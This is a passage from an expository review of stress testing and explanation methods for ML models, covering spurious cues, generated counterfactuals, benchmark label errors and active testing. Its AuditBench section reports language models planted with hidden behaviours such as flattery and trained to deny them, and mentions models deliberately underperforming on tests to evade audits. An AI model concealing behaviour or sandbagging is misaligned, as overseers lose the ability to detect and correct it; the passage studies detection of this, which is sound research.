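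The earlier steps also have problems. Filtering removed an average of 86% of the generated pictures, leaving about 2,100 per combination. The average FID of the pictures near the boundary was 250 points worse than before filtering. Some of that increase is expected with small sets of ambiguous pictures, but many of the pictures may look bad.

The clusters were not very distinct. The researchers measured them with the silhouette score, which for one picture is

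(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is its average distance to pictures in its own cluster and *b* is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The maximum is 1. The averages ranged from 0.26 to 0.52, and a score of 0.26 means that a picture is only about a quarter closer to its own cluster than to the next. These scores are also somewhat flattering, because the researchers tuned the clustering to maximise them. The best number of clusters tended to be near one end of the permitted range or the other, with no clear pattern, so there may be no natural set of types to explain. The 7-or-1 example had the highest silhouette score of the 15.

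### Are explanations reliable near the boundary?

SHAP can help explain a classifier's near-tie on an ambiguous picture by identifying the parts of the picture that conflict. Suppose the classifier's average output for "7" is 48% and its output for a particular picture is 51%. The SHAP shares must add up to the 3-point difference, perhaps +17 for the stem and −14 for the missing bar.

If a slight change lowers the output for 7 to 49%, the classifier's answer switches to "1", even though the shares may hardly have changed. An explanation of "the model's answer" would then switch from reasons for 7 to reasons for 1. Testers can avoid this by explaining the output for the same class each time.

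Brightness can mislead too. For two classes, the derivative of the probability *p* is

*p*(1 − *p*) × the derivative of the gap between the raw scores.

The multiplier is 0.25 at 50% confidence and about 0.01 at 99%. A saliency map based on probabilities would therefore be about 25 times as strong for an ambiguous picture as for a high-confidence error with the same score derivatives. Maps based on raw scores don't have this problem.

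Neither precaution helps if the score derivatives change sharply from one picture to the next. Testers could check for this by adding a little noise to a picture near the boundary and comparing the maps before and after. Gomes and colleagues report no such check, so it is unclear how far their explanations apply beyond the pictures they chose.

### When nobody suspects the cue

The choice of input also matters when a model gets the right answers for the wrong reason. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted misleading cues in training pictures and tested whether explanations would reveal them. The pictures were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The cues were a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background, and each appeared in only one class, such as hand X-rays of children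 before puberty.

To confirm that a model relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to pictures the model had placed in other classes and counted how often the model switched its answer to the cue's class. They called a model spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

They then compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. These are the results for hand X-rays and the hospital tag:

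| Comparison | Three heat-map methods | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged pictures, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged pictures, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal models on untagged pictures | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

The heat maps highlighted the tag fairly well when it was in the picture. But they also partly highlighted it for models that didn't use it, so a highlighted tag doesn't prove that a model is flawed. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blur.

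Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last row that maps of untagged pictures wouldn't alert anyone to the problem. The numbers support this only for Guided Backprop. For the other methods, the maps from spurious and normal models were only weakly similar. That difference might be a warning sign or might be normal for any two separately trained networks.

The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants were in two groups, and only one knew about the possible cues. The table gives median ratings.

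| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who knew about the cues and were shown the importance of named concepts clearly rejected the spurious model. Explanations helped the others somewhat. People with heat maps rated the spurious model a point lower than the normal one, but their median rating of 3 would not have stopped anyone from using it.

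Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise people who suspect a visible cue to explain the model's answers on pictures that contain it. A stress test could supply those pictures, and the advice supports the premise that the choice of input matters. But their own check for spurious models was already a stress test. Once someone suspects the tag, they can measure the model's reliance on it directly, without a heat map, by adding it to pictures and counting how many answers change.

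### What a computer can read in a heat map

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object to the similarity measures. In an artificial test, they scored ideal heat maps and pure noise on three measures taken from Adebayo and colleagues. The ideal maps scored between 0.990 and 1.000 and the noise between 0.965 and 0.996, so these measures barely distinguish ideal explanations from noise.

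Their alternative is to train a network to detect whether an explanation came from a spurious model. For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe and noise), they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal classifiers to recognise simple shapes. They then trained the detector on explanations from 70 models of each kind. The score is the detector's accuracy on explanations from the other 60 models, where guessing would get 50%.

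With heat maps, the detector was right 72% to 83% of the time on flat shapes and at least 98% of the time on three-dimensional ones. On the three-dimensional shapes, it was almost as accurate for cue-free pictures from other classes, although people would see nothing wrong in those pictures' heat maps.

The choice of picture mattered much more for the flat shapes. For the square, the detector was right about 90% of the time when the picture contained the cue. Without the cue, it was right 84% of the time for pictures from the cue's class and 59% for the rest.

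Cardozo and colleagues show that heat maps can contain more information about a flaw than people notice. But they trained their detector on 140 models with planted flaws, using a separate set for each cue. Someone debugging one model who doesn't suspect a particular cue has no such collection. It would be more useful to know whether a detector trained on squares and stripes can recognise models that rely on some other cue.

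### How many failures does the test set already contain?

Stress tests add less to explanation methods when the test set already contains plenty of failures. Booth and colleagues looked for wrong answers given with at least 85% confidence. They found 84 in MNIST's test set, but 60 of these were mislabelled pictures, leaving only 24 real errors. In 15,000 test scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, they found 28 errors of the kinds they were looking for.

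Fashion-MNIST, by contrast, had 802 confident errors among its 10,000 clothing pictures. The researchers rechecked 93 of them and found that 51 were real, so the test set probably contained several hundred real errors. Harder tests supply even more. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gets about a quarter of the problems in MATH wrong. Anyone who wants to explain errors in such cases can start with the test set.

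A test set may still lack a particular kind of failure. None of the test scenes led the classifier to report two cylinders confidently and wrongly, but Bayes-TrEx generated some that did. It also found that a clothing classifier trained without any bags confidently labelled some bags as ankle boots, although no bag in the test set received that label. The scarcity of failures therefore depends on which kind the tester is interested in, as well as on the model's accuracy.

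### Explanations made of new pictures

Some explanation methods generate pictures themselves, so the same picture can be a stress test and an explanation. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, in *DiG-IN*, adjust the starting noise and text instructions of a diffusion model until its picture has some chosen effect on a classifier. To find differences between classifiers *f* and *g*, for example, they maximise

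*f*'s confidence in a class − *g*'s confidence in that class.

The researchers compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with a version of CLIP that picks the class whose name best matches the picture. The search found images of waffles that CLIP called waffle irons, stone bridges that it called steel arch bridges, and ordinary spoons on wooden tables that it called wooden spoons. The researchers then retrieved real photographs of these subjects and showed examples with the same errors. The pattern suggests that CLIP makes these errors because it matches parts of a class name instead of the object the name refers to.

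For a single photograph, DiG-IN can make a counterfactual explanation, a small realistic change that switches the classifier's answer to a chosen class. It balances raising the classifier's confidence in that class against limiting changes to the image, mainly in the background. Augustin and colleagues applied this method to images of viaducts, 14% of which CLIP had misclassified as steel arch bridges. The changes that corrected the answer altered the shape of the arch, so CLIP seems to rely on shape to distinguish the two classes.

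Another version of DiG-IN changes the activity of one neuron. Applied to a neuron associated with sand, it removed the sand around a fiddler crab in one photograph, and the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" fell from 93% to 4%. In a second photograph, the confidence fell from 86% to 16%.

These examples are persuasive because people can see the change, but the generator is optimising against the classifier it is supposed to explain. Small changes that people don't notice could account for part of the effect, as they do in adversarial attacks. Real photographs of crabs away from sand would be a separate test. In a user study, people rated 76.0% of DiG-IN's counterfactual pictures as realistic, compared with 40.4% for an earlier method, but realism doesn't establish that the visible change caused the classifier's new answer.

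Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, in *Explaining in Diffusion*, begin with a list of possible causes. Their method, DiffEx, asks a model that handles pictures and text to list the features of a domain, from broad ones such as "beard" to specific ones such as "goatee". A diffusion model then adds each feature to a set of pictures. The feature's influence is

|average score after the edit − average score before the edit|.

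DiffEx avoids trying every combination by keeping the most influential broad features and testing only their subtypes. It found that a collar makes a cat-or-dog classifier more likely to answer "dog", perhaps because collars were more common on dogs than on cats in its training pictures. Adding a collar is also a stress test of the third type, since it shouldn't change the classifier's answer.

In a test with a bird classifier, people picked the right feature 88.4% of the time with DiffEx and 53% of the time with Grad-CAM, a heat-map method. A heat map can show that the head matters but not whether its colour or its crest is responsible. The comparison measures how easily people recognised each feature, so it can't establish which explanations were true. DiffEx tests only the features on its list, and an edit may also change other things.

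### Finding weak points from a model's internals

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) uses an explanation tool, the sparse autoencoder, to look for weak points. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, ideally each for one concept. Another language model labels each feature with a phrase such as "mathematical addition operator in calculations".

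The score for a concept is an average of the model's results, weighted by how active the concept was on each question:

concept score = sum of (result × activity) / sum of activity.

Suppose a concept has an activity of 0.8 on a question the model gets wrong and 0.2 on one it gets right. The model's plain accuracy is 50%, but its score for the concept is 20%. This score is calculated for each benchmark and then averaged.

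In tests on ten benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B's weak concepts included dates, palindromes, addition, and politely refusing inappropriate requests. Its strongest concepts included loops in computer programs and commitments to help. Across 100 repeats of the analysis, each leaving out a random 20% of the questions, the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.014.

The scores are therefore stable, but the labels may be misleading. A language model judged 4.9% to 34.5% of Llama's concepts relevant, depending on the benchmark. If a concept about refusing requests is faintly active on mathematics problems, its low score may have nothing to do with refusals. Bohacek and colleagues also warn that a concept may score badly because it is active on the hardest questions. A stress test could check this by asking new questions about the concept at several levels of difficulty.

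The method also can't detect a gap if the model has no internal feature for the concept, a limitation that ordinary stress tests don't share. For example, if a model knew nothing about some area of law, that area might not appear on the list, although a few questions about it would expose the problem.

### Planted flaws in clinical models

The most direct way to compare methods is to plant a flaw in a model and see which methods detect it. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models to predict outcomes after a stroke. They made three copies of each model and gave every copy one flaw. The copy underestimated risk for a group of patients, reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or had a sudden jump in risk at some age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

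GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could submit imaginary patients and see the predictions, but it could not see the model's internals. Across the 72 audits of the 24 models with a planted flaw, it found the flaw in 69 and listed it first in 68 of them. The three audits of a model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 models, and the 95% interval for the success rate is 80% to 99%. A program the researchers wrote to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24.

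GPT-6 Astra also wrote a simplified formula for each model. On average, the formulas reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs (before conversion to probabilities), so queries alone were enough for a fairly faithful explanation. But the typical formula had 128 terms, too many for a doctor to take in at a glance. Access to the internal weights of two neural networks raised the figure for those networks only from 94.7% to 95.1%.

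False alarms were a bigger problem. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 60% failed the planned check. Most of these described real features that were too small to pass, but 15% of the 1,089 reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of models without a planted flaw.

These experiments are also relevant to models that people can read directly, such as logistic regressions. A logistic regression multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, so the weights describe its behaviour for every patient, and nobody has to choose an input to explain. The one flaw that GPT-6 Astra missed, a reversed risk factor, was in a model of this kind. If training had caused the reversal, a doctor could have spotted the weight's wrong sign. But Liu and Yang added the flaws to the models'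 outputs and left the weights unchanged, so reading the weights would not have revealed this one. An error in the software around a real model could go unnoticed in the same way, and only tests of the outputs would expose it.

A readable model isn't always easy to audit. GPT-6 Astra reported an average of 4.1 problems per audit for neural networks and 22.5 for explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate curve for each input and a few for pairs of inputs. These curves consist of many small steps, and most of the reports were about the steps. Readable models also still need testing because their weights alone can't show how often they are wrong about real patients.

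### Planted behaviours in language models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or a bias against AI regulation, and had also been trained not to admit it. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version and then made ten guesses about its behaviour.

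At least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations that used only ordinary conversation. The most successful tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings for the model under test to continue. This tool resembles a stress test because it searches for revealing inputs without looking inside the model.

Tools that examined or altered the model's internals helped only in some cases. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on versions that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confession. On versions with the stronger training, the tools lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points. The investigator sometimes wasted time on false leads or failed to work out what a useful clue meant.

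Explanation methods can suggest which inputs to test. In one case, the investigator identified a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw internal features related to regulation, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts. But two tools that generated varied inputs did better, with 15 successes each.

These results may understate what internal tools can do, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best current models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better investigators to make better use of their tools. But training a model in one narrow behaviour can leave unusually clear traces inside it, which may make these tools look more useful than they would be on naturally occurring flaws. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also warns that success with planted behaviours may not carry over to natural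 ones.

Tools that examine a model's internals may be more useful when the model doesn't explain its own behaviour accurately. *Pando* (2026) compares these tools with ordinary questioning under the same limit on questions. Questioning did at least as well as every internal method when models explained their behaviour faithfully, but methods that use derivatives to measure the influence of each part of the input had an advantage when the explanation was missing or misleading.

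Behaviour alone may also be hardest to interpret when a model is deceptive. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which investigators without internal access couldn't identify models that were deliberately doing badly on tests. A stress test would record those wrong answers as ordinary failures, and a developer might then retrain the model on material it already knew.

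## Whether the failures found are real, and how common they are

A wrong answer in a stress test doesn't always reveal a weakness in the model. The input may be meaningless, the reference answer may be wrong, or the model may get the same input right on the next attempt. Even if every failure is real, a test full of hard inputs exaggerates how often the model fails in use.

### Generated pictures that change class

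As with HyNeA's pictures, a change in the classifier's prediction counts as a failure only if the altered picture still belongs to its original class. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) measured how often altered pictures still belong to their original class.

They compared a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model on five tasks: MNIST, house numbers, CIFAR-10, and ImageNet pictures of teddy bears and of pizza. Each generator made 100 starting pictures per task. For every one that the classifier recognised, a genetic algorithm made 25 variations of its code, kept and recombined the best 10, and repeated this up to 250 times. It tried to minimise

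confidence in the original class − highest confidence in any other class,

and stopped once this became negative. Two online workers then looked at each picture and either chose its class or marked it as invalid, and 364 people took part in all. The table gives the number of pictures that people judged valid and still in the original class, out of all those that changed the classifier's answer. It covers the larger of two step sizes.

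| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| Teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Only 363 of the 1,104 apparent failures (33%) passed both checks. Another 324 were valid pictures that no longer showed their original class, so the classifier's new answer may well have been right. The other 417 were invalid, or the two workers disagreed about them.

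No generator was best everywhere. The diffusion model did very well on pizza and very badly on house numbers. The VAE's good percentage on teddy bears comes from only 14 of the 100 starting pictures, because the classifier didn't recognise the other 86. Maryam and colleagues write that the diffusion model kept up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but their table gives 37 pictures for the diffusion model and 5 for the GAN, a ratio of about seven.

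They also conclude that larger steps speed up the search without clearly making the pictures worse. Most of their results fit this conclusion, with some exceptions. On house numbers, the diffusion model's real failures fell from 15 of 66 with small steps to 4 of 95 with large ones.

People can check each picture's validity and class before counting the failures. Automatic validators usually measure only how much a picture differs from the training data, so they wouldn't detect that a 4 had become a convincing 9. If there are too many pictures to check, people can check a random sample. If 33 of 100 sampled failures are real, a collection of 1,000 probably contains between 240 and 420 real ones.

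In *GIFTbench*, a 2026 paper describing a tool based on this work, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues similarly advise that only validated failures are a reliable basis for analysing or retraining a model. They show four pictures of pizza that a classifier labelled as trifle, and suggest that it confuses pizzas seen from above with desserts of cream and red berries. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would take more than four pictures.

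### Wrong reference answers

Suppose 1% of the labels in a test set are wrong, and a model makes mistakes on 0.5% of inputs. Among 10,000 inputs, 100 have wrong labels. The model answers about 99.5 of those correctly, but these answers count as mistakes because they don't match the labels. It also makes about 49.5 real mistakes on the other 9,900 inputs. Label errors therefore account for about two thirds of the 149 apparent failures.

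In general, if *v* is the share of wrong labels and *e* is the model's error rate, the share of apparent failures that are really label errors is

*v*(1 − *e*) / [*v*(1 − *e*) + *e*(1 − *v*)].

For a model that errs 5% of the time, wrong labels account for only 16% of the apparent errors. Checking labels therefore matters more as models improve. Booth and colleagues examined 84 confident MNIST "errors", of which 60 (71%) were mislabelled pictures, close to the figure in the example. Their computer-drawn scenes didn't have this problem, because the description used to draw each scene also supplied the label.

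A benchmark has the same weakness if its makers keep only questions that models get wrong. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, tested each question on leading language models and could submit it only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions, which expert review reduced to a public set of 2,500.

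Capable models fail questions with wrong answer keys as well as very hard questions, so both get through the filter. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had involved wrong keys, and the models had failed all of them, those 3,500 would have made up 27% of the 13,000 that got through, and the expert reviewers would have had to find them.

The experts who reviewed the questions in Humanity's Last Exam missed some wrong answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature. The experts had spent only a few minutes on each question, and the rules didn't require a full accuracy check. Scale AI later did its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

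Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, rechecked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 as they were, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which scorers ignore, so these counts overstate the effect on scores. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% on the questions whose wording or answer changed, and from 33% to 43% on the whole exam.

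The wrong answer keys had also made models look more overconfident than they were. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the revised questions fell from 63 to 28. When the key is wrong, a confident correct answer is scored as a high-confidence error, so a search for such errors will find many faulty questions.

Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as part of the evidence for correcting the answer keys. This may have pushed some keys towards answers that models tend to give, but experts made the final decisions. Wrong keys had lowered the scores of all seven models in the main table, and correcting them left the models' order unchanged except for breaking one tie.

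### Faulty tests of programming ability

Programming benchmarks use automatic tests instead of answer keys, but the tests can be wrong too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the reviews found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

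In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. A program that meets every requirement in the description will still fail unless its author happens to choose that name. Tests in other problems check for features that aren't in their descriptions.

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that 5% to 10% of all the problems in the benchmark were invalid. Faults are far more common than that among the problems that were difficult for o3. But the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16% of the benchmark, so the two estimates can't both be right by the same standard. The engineers in OpenAI's audit probably judged the problems more strictly.

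OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI-assisted reviewers judged 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% to be. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, so it must have passed some that were judged broken. Some tests accept incomplete solutions, so faulty tests can miss real failures as well as produce false ones.

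### How to check the answers

Agreement between models can help find wrong answer keys. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit in which Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 612 medical questions, seeing each question and its key but no other model's answer. It found fault with 60 (13%) of the 445 questions on which four leading models disagreed. It found fault with 59 (63%) of the 94 questions that all twelve models had missed and on which at least eight had chosen the same answer.

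In 45 cases, the auditor's answer matched the one the other models had chosen. That could mean the answer key is wrong or all the models share a mistake, so doctors need to review these questions. Removing the 125 questions that the audit flagged raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. The models' ranking stayed the same, except that two tied models were no longer tied.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examines 27 items on which every ordinary language model disagreed with the benchmark about which response was best. Some of the benchmark's labels were wrong. For example, on a request to summarise human impact on the Earth, the benchmark preferred a vague overview to a response that listed five specific kinds of damage. Other items had no right answer because the choice was a matter of taste.

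Testers who check only apparent failures will miss false successes, where a wrong answer key matches a model's wrong answer. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents an Arabic language model, describes checking every benchmark item that at least one of several strong models got wrong, and acknowledges that this misses faults in items that all the models got right. Corrections made this way also tend to raise scores, because they remove failures but not false successes. It is better to include a random sample of apparent successes and have reviewers check all the items without knowing which ones the model appeared to get right.

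Some failures remain after benchmark errors are corrected. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised fifteen popular benchmarks to remove label errors and ambiguous questions. The leading models of the time still failed some simple tasks, including primary-school mathematics problems. The label errors had made these failures harder to see, because people who know that a benchmark contains mistakes may attribute the last few percent of wrong answers to those mistakes.

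### Failures that don't recur

Suppose a language model has a 20% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions wrong every time it is asked. In a single run, it will fail about 200. If a tester repeats those 200, the model will get about 160 right, because it was no more likely to fail them than the other questions.

Random noise is a more serious problem in searches for the worst failure. If 64 inputs are equally difficult but each measurement is noisy, the highest of the 64 measurements will typically be more than two standard deviations above the average. The search will report that input as a weak point even though it is no harder than the others.

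Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, separate three questions: whether a search finds a failure, whether the failure happens again, and whether it persists when the input changes slightly. They tested world models, which predict what will happen in an environment after a series of actions. Robots can use these models for planning. In their main environment, a simulated robot pushes a block towards a target.

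BasinLens searches for failures by combining a surrogate like ProEval's with changes to one setting at a time. In a comparison with two other methods, each search could try 64 of 12,016 possible starting conditions. A condition's score was based on the average of the four largest prediction errors in eight runs, and a score of at least 1.60 counted as a discovery. BasinLens made a discovery in 54.7% of searches, compared with 40.6% for a surrogate alone and 10.9% for random search. The difference between BasinLens and the surrogate alone could be chance (*p* = 0.061).

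A rerun of 24 conditions chosen by BasinLens, using 16 new random seeds, tested whether the failures recurred. The average score was 1.311, compared with 1.186 for the default starting condition. This is limited evidence, because the gap is small and the comparison is with a single condition.

The evidence that failures persist under small changes is much stronger. Shi and colleagues took eight of the worst conditions, changed one setting at a time by one step, and ran the resulting conditions with new seeds. The average score was 1.252 around the worst conditions, 0.608 around conditions that had scored in the middle, and 0.546 around random ones. At least in this environment, the search had found regions of bad predictions rather than isolated failures.

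The three experiments used separate sets of starting conditions, so they don't show what share of the failures found would pass both later checks. That share would be the most useful figure for someone deciding how much to trust a newly found failure.

A faulty measuring tool could also produce recurring failures. Shi and colleagues used a separate probe to read positions from the world model's internal state, and any error in the probe would look like an error in the prediction. In one case from another environment, changing the starting position raised the prediction error from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels. The probe's own error rose only from 1.13 to 1.66 pixels, which is too small to explain the failure.

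### From the stress-test rate to the rate in use

Suppose a classifier has low confidence on 2% of the inputs it receives and gets 30% of those wrong. It gets 0.5% of the others wrong. Its true error rate is

0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 1.09%.

A tester who uses equal numbers of both kinds will find an error rate of 15.25%, which is 14 times as high. To correct this, the tester can give each input the weight

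share of its kind in use / share of its kind in the test.

| | Low-confidence inputs | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Share in use | 2% | 98% |
| Number in a test of 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Expected errors | 150 | 2.5 |
| Weight | 0.04 | 1.96 |

The weighted error rate is (150 × 0.04 + 2.5 × 1.96) / 1,000 = 1.09%, as it should be.

The correction works only if the tester knows how common each kind of input is in use and picks inputs at random within each kind. If the tester picks the strangest low-confidence inputs, the 30% will be too high, and reweighting the group cannot fix it. Generated pictures are even harder to correct for, because nobody knows how often similar pictures occur in use. A tester who searches them can establish that a failure exists, but not how often users will meet it. Shi and colleagues likewise warn that a valid input need not be common.

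### Active testing

Reweighting gives the right answer on average, but a badly chosen test can still be inefficient. In the example, the weighted estimate from 500 inputs of each kind has a standard error of 0.31 percentage points, barely better than the 0.33 points from a plain random sample of 1,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the rare errors among ordinary inputs, and the tester has checked only 500 of those inputs.

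Neyman allocation, a standard method from survey statistics, does better. It sets the number of inputs from each group in proportion to

share of the group in use × standard deviation of the loss within the group.

Here the products are 0.02 × 0.458 = 0.009 and 0.98 × 0.071 = 0.069, so the tester should check about 117 low-confidence inputs, still far more than their 2% share, and 883 others. The standard error falls to 0.25 points, and a random sample would need about 1,760 inputs to match it. A tester who only wanted to collect failures would check only low-confidence inputs, so the best test for finding failures differs from the best one for estimating their rate.

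Active testing extends this idea to individual inputs. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) considers a tester who has a pool of *N* unlabelled inputs but can afford to label only *M* of them. The tester picks inputs one at a time, giving a higher probability to those that seem more informative. A simple average of the losses would be biased, so the method uses an estimator called LURE, which multiplies the loss on the *m*th pick by

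1 + [(*N* − *M*) / (*N* − *m*)] × [1 / ((*N* − *m* + 1) × *q*) − 1],

where *q* is the probability with which the tester picked that input. If every remaining input had the same chance, *q* would be 1/(*N* − *m* + 1) and the weight would be exactly 1. Suppose *N* is 10,000 and *M* is 1,000. If the first pick had 25 times the usual chance, its weight is about 0.14. If it had half the usual chance, its weight is 1.9.

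This is useful for language models because a person may have to write or check each reference answer. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) applies Neyman's rule to language models and to models that also handle other kinds of input. The allocation can only be approximate because the tester doesn't know how much the losses vary until the labels arrive. Like LURE, the method is meant to give an estimate that is right on average.

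As with any test set, a precise estimate for the pool is useful only if the pool resembles the inputs that users provide.

### Tests built against one model

People often use hard test sets to compare models other than the one that helped create them. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested whether such comparisons are fair. They took 18 language models and four question sets, and used each model in turn as the "adversary" that determines which questions to keep.

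The filter, called AFLite, first trains the adversary on a small part of the training data and records how the adversary represents each question internally. It then repeatedly trains many simple classifiers on random subsets of these representations and removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right.

Filtering with stronger adversaries left questions that were harder for every model. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After the strongest adversary filtered it, no model scored above 45%, while guessing would score about 33%. The models' ranking also changed a lot depending on which adversary did the filtering.

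Part of that instability is noise. The filtered scores on MNLI and a similar set were between about 35% and 45%, so a few questions could move a model several places in the ranking. The original ranking was also uncertain, since the four best models on MNLI had all scored between 90.2% and 90.8%.

When Phang and colleagues tested a model on questions filtered with the same pre-trained model, it usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. Noise doesn't explain this pattern. A test built from one model's weak points is therefore unfair to that model and to others trained from the same starting point.

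The filter also tended to keep questions that people disagreed on. In two of the sets, five people had labelled each question, and they agreed less on the questions that stronger adversaries kept. Some of these questions may be difficult, but others may be ambiguous or mislabelled, so comparisons on the filtered set depend heavily on its most disputed answers. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for these questions and asking models to predict how people's answers are split.

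There is less evidence about questions that people write to defeat a model. In the second and third rounds of one such set, ANLI, the writers tried to defeat RoBERTa-Large. That model scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored near chance. Only the largest models of a newer type did better. The study included only two models that the writers had worked against, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

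Filtering with several different models should spread the disadvantage more evenly, though it takes more computation and would still favour disputed questions. A developer can also leave the adversary out of the comparison. Without such precautions, the first scores on a new benchmark are hard to interpret. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* acknowledges that low scores on Humanity's Last Exam partly result from how its makers chose the questions, and warns that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

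### When a search finds nothing

If a random sample of n inputs produces no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the model's failure rate, with 95% confidence. The rule doesn't apply to a search for failures, because the inputs a search tries aren't a random sample. When a search finds no failures, how strongly that suggests there are none depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed.

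Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious fault of some kind, and a search would find it with probability *d*. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the fault exists falls to

0.2 × (1 − *d*) / [0.2 × (1 − *d*) + 0.8].

If *d* is 95%, the result is about 1%. It is 10% if *d* is 54.7%, as BasinLens achieved, and 18% if *d* is 10.9%, as with random search, which is barely lower than before. All the searches in that experiment covered the same starting conditions, and some found bad ones. A developer who ran a single random search would most likely have found nothing and might have concluded that the world model was sound.

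A tester can estimate *d* by planting faults in copies of the model and counting how many the search finds, as Liu and Yang did with clinical models. The estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones. Booth and colleagues also warn that designers and users may come to trust a model too much if Bayes-TrEx finds no bad examples.

### Retraining on the failures

Developers can add the failures to the training data, but the model may then learn any errors in the test. In the VAE's results on MNIST, 37 of the 99 apparent failures were valid digits that had changed class. Adding them under their old labels would teach the classifier to label some 9s as 4s.

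Correct labels don't guarantee an improvement either. Suppose retraining lowers the error rate on low-confidence inputs from 30% to 20% but raises it on all others from 0.5% to 0.8%. The half-and-half stress test improves from 15.25% to 10.4%. Yet the error rate in use rises from 1.09% to

0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.8% = 1.18%.

Phang and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which researchers trained models on questions that people had written to defeat a model. These models did better on other questions of that type but worse on questions from different sources. Collecting such questions over many rounds led to better results. Models trained on data filtered with AFLite did better on outside data, so filtering may work differently from writing new questions.

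A developer who retrains a model on its failures should keep some of them out of the training data, to check whether the model has learned more than the examples it was trained on. The developer also still needs to run the ordinary test set, to detect any loss of performance on other inputs, and to search the retrained model for weak points again.
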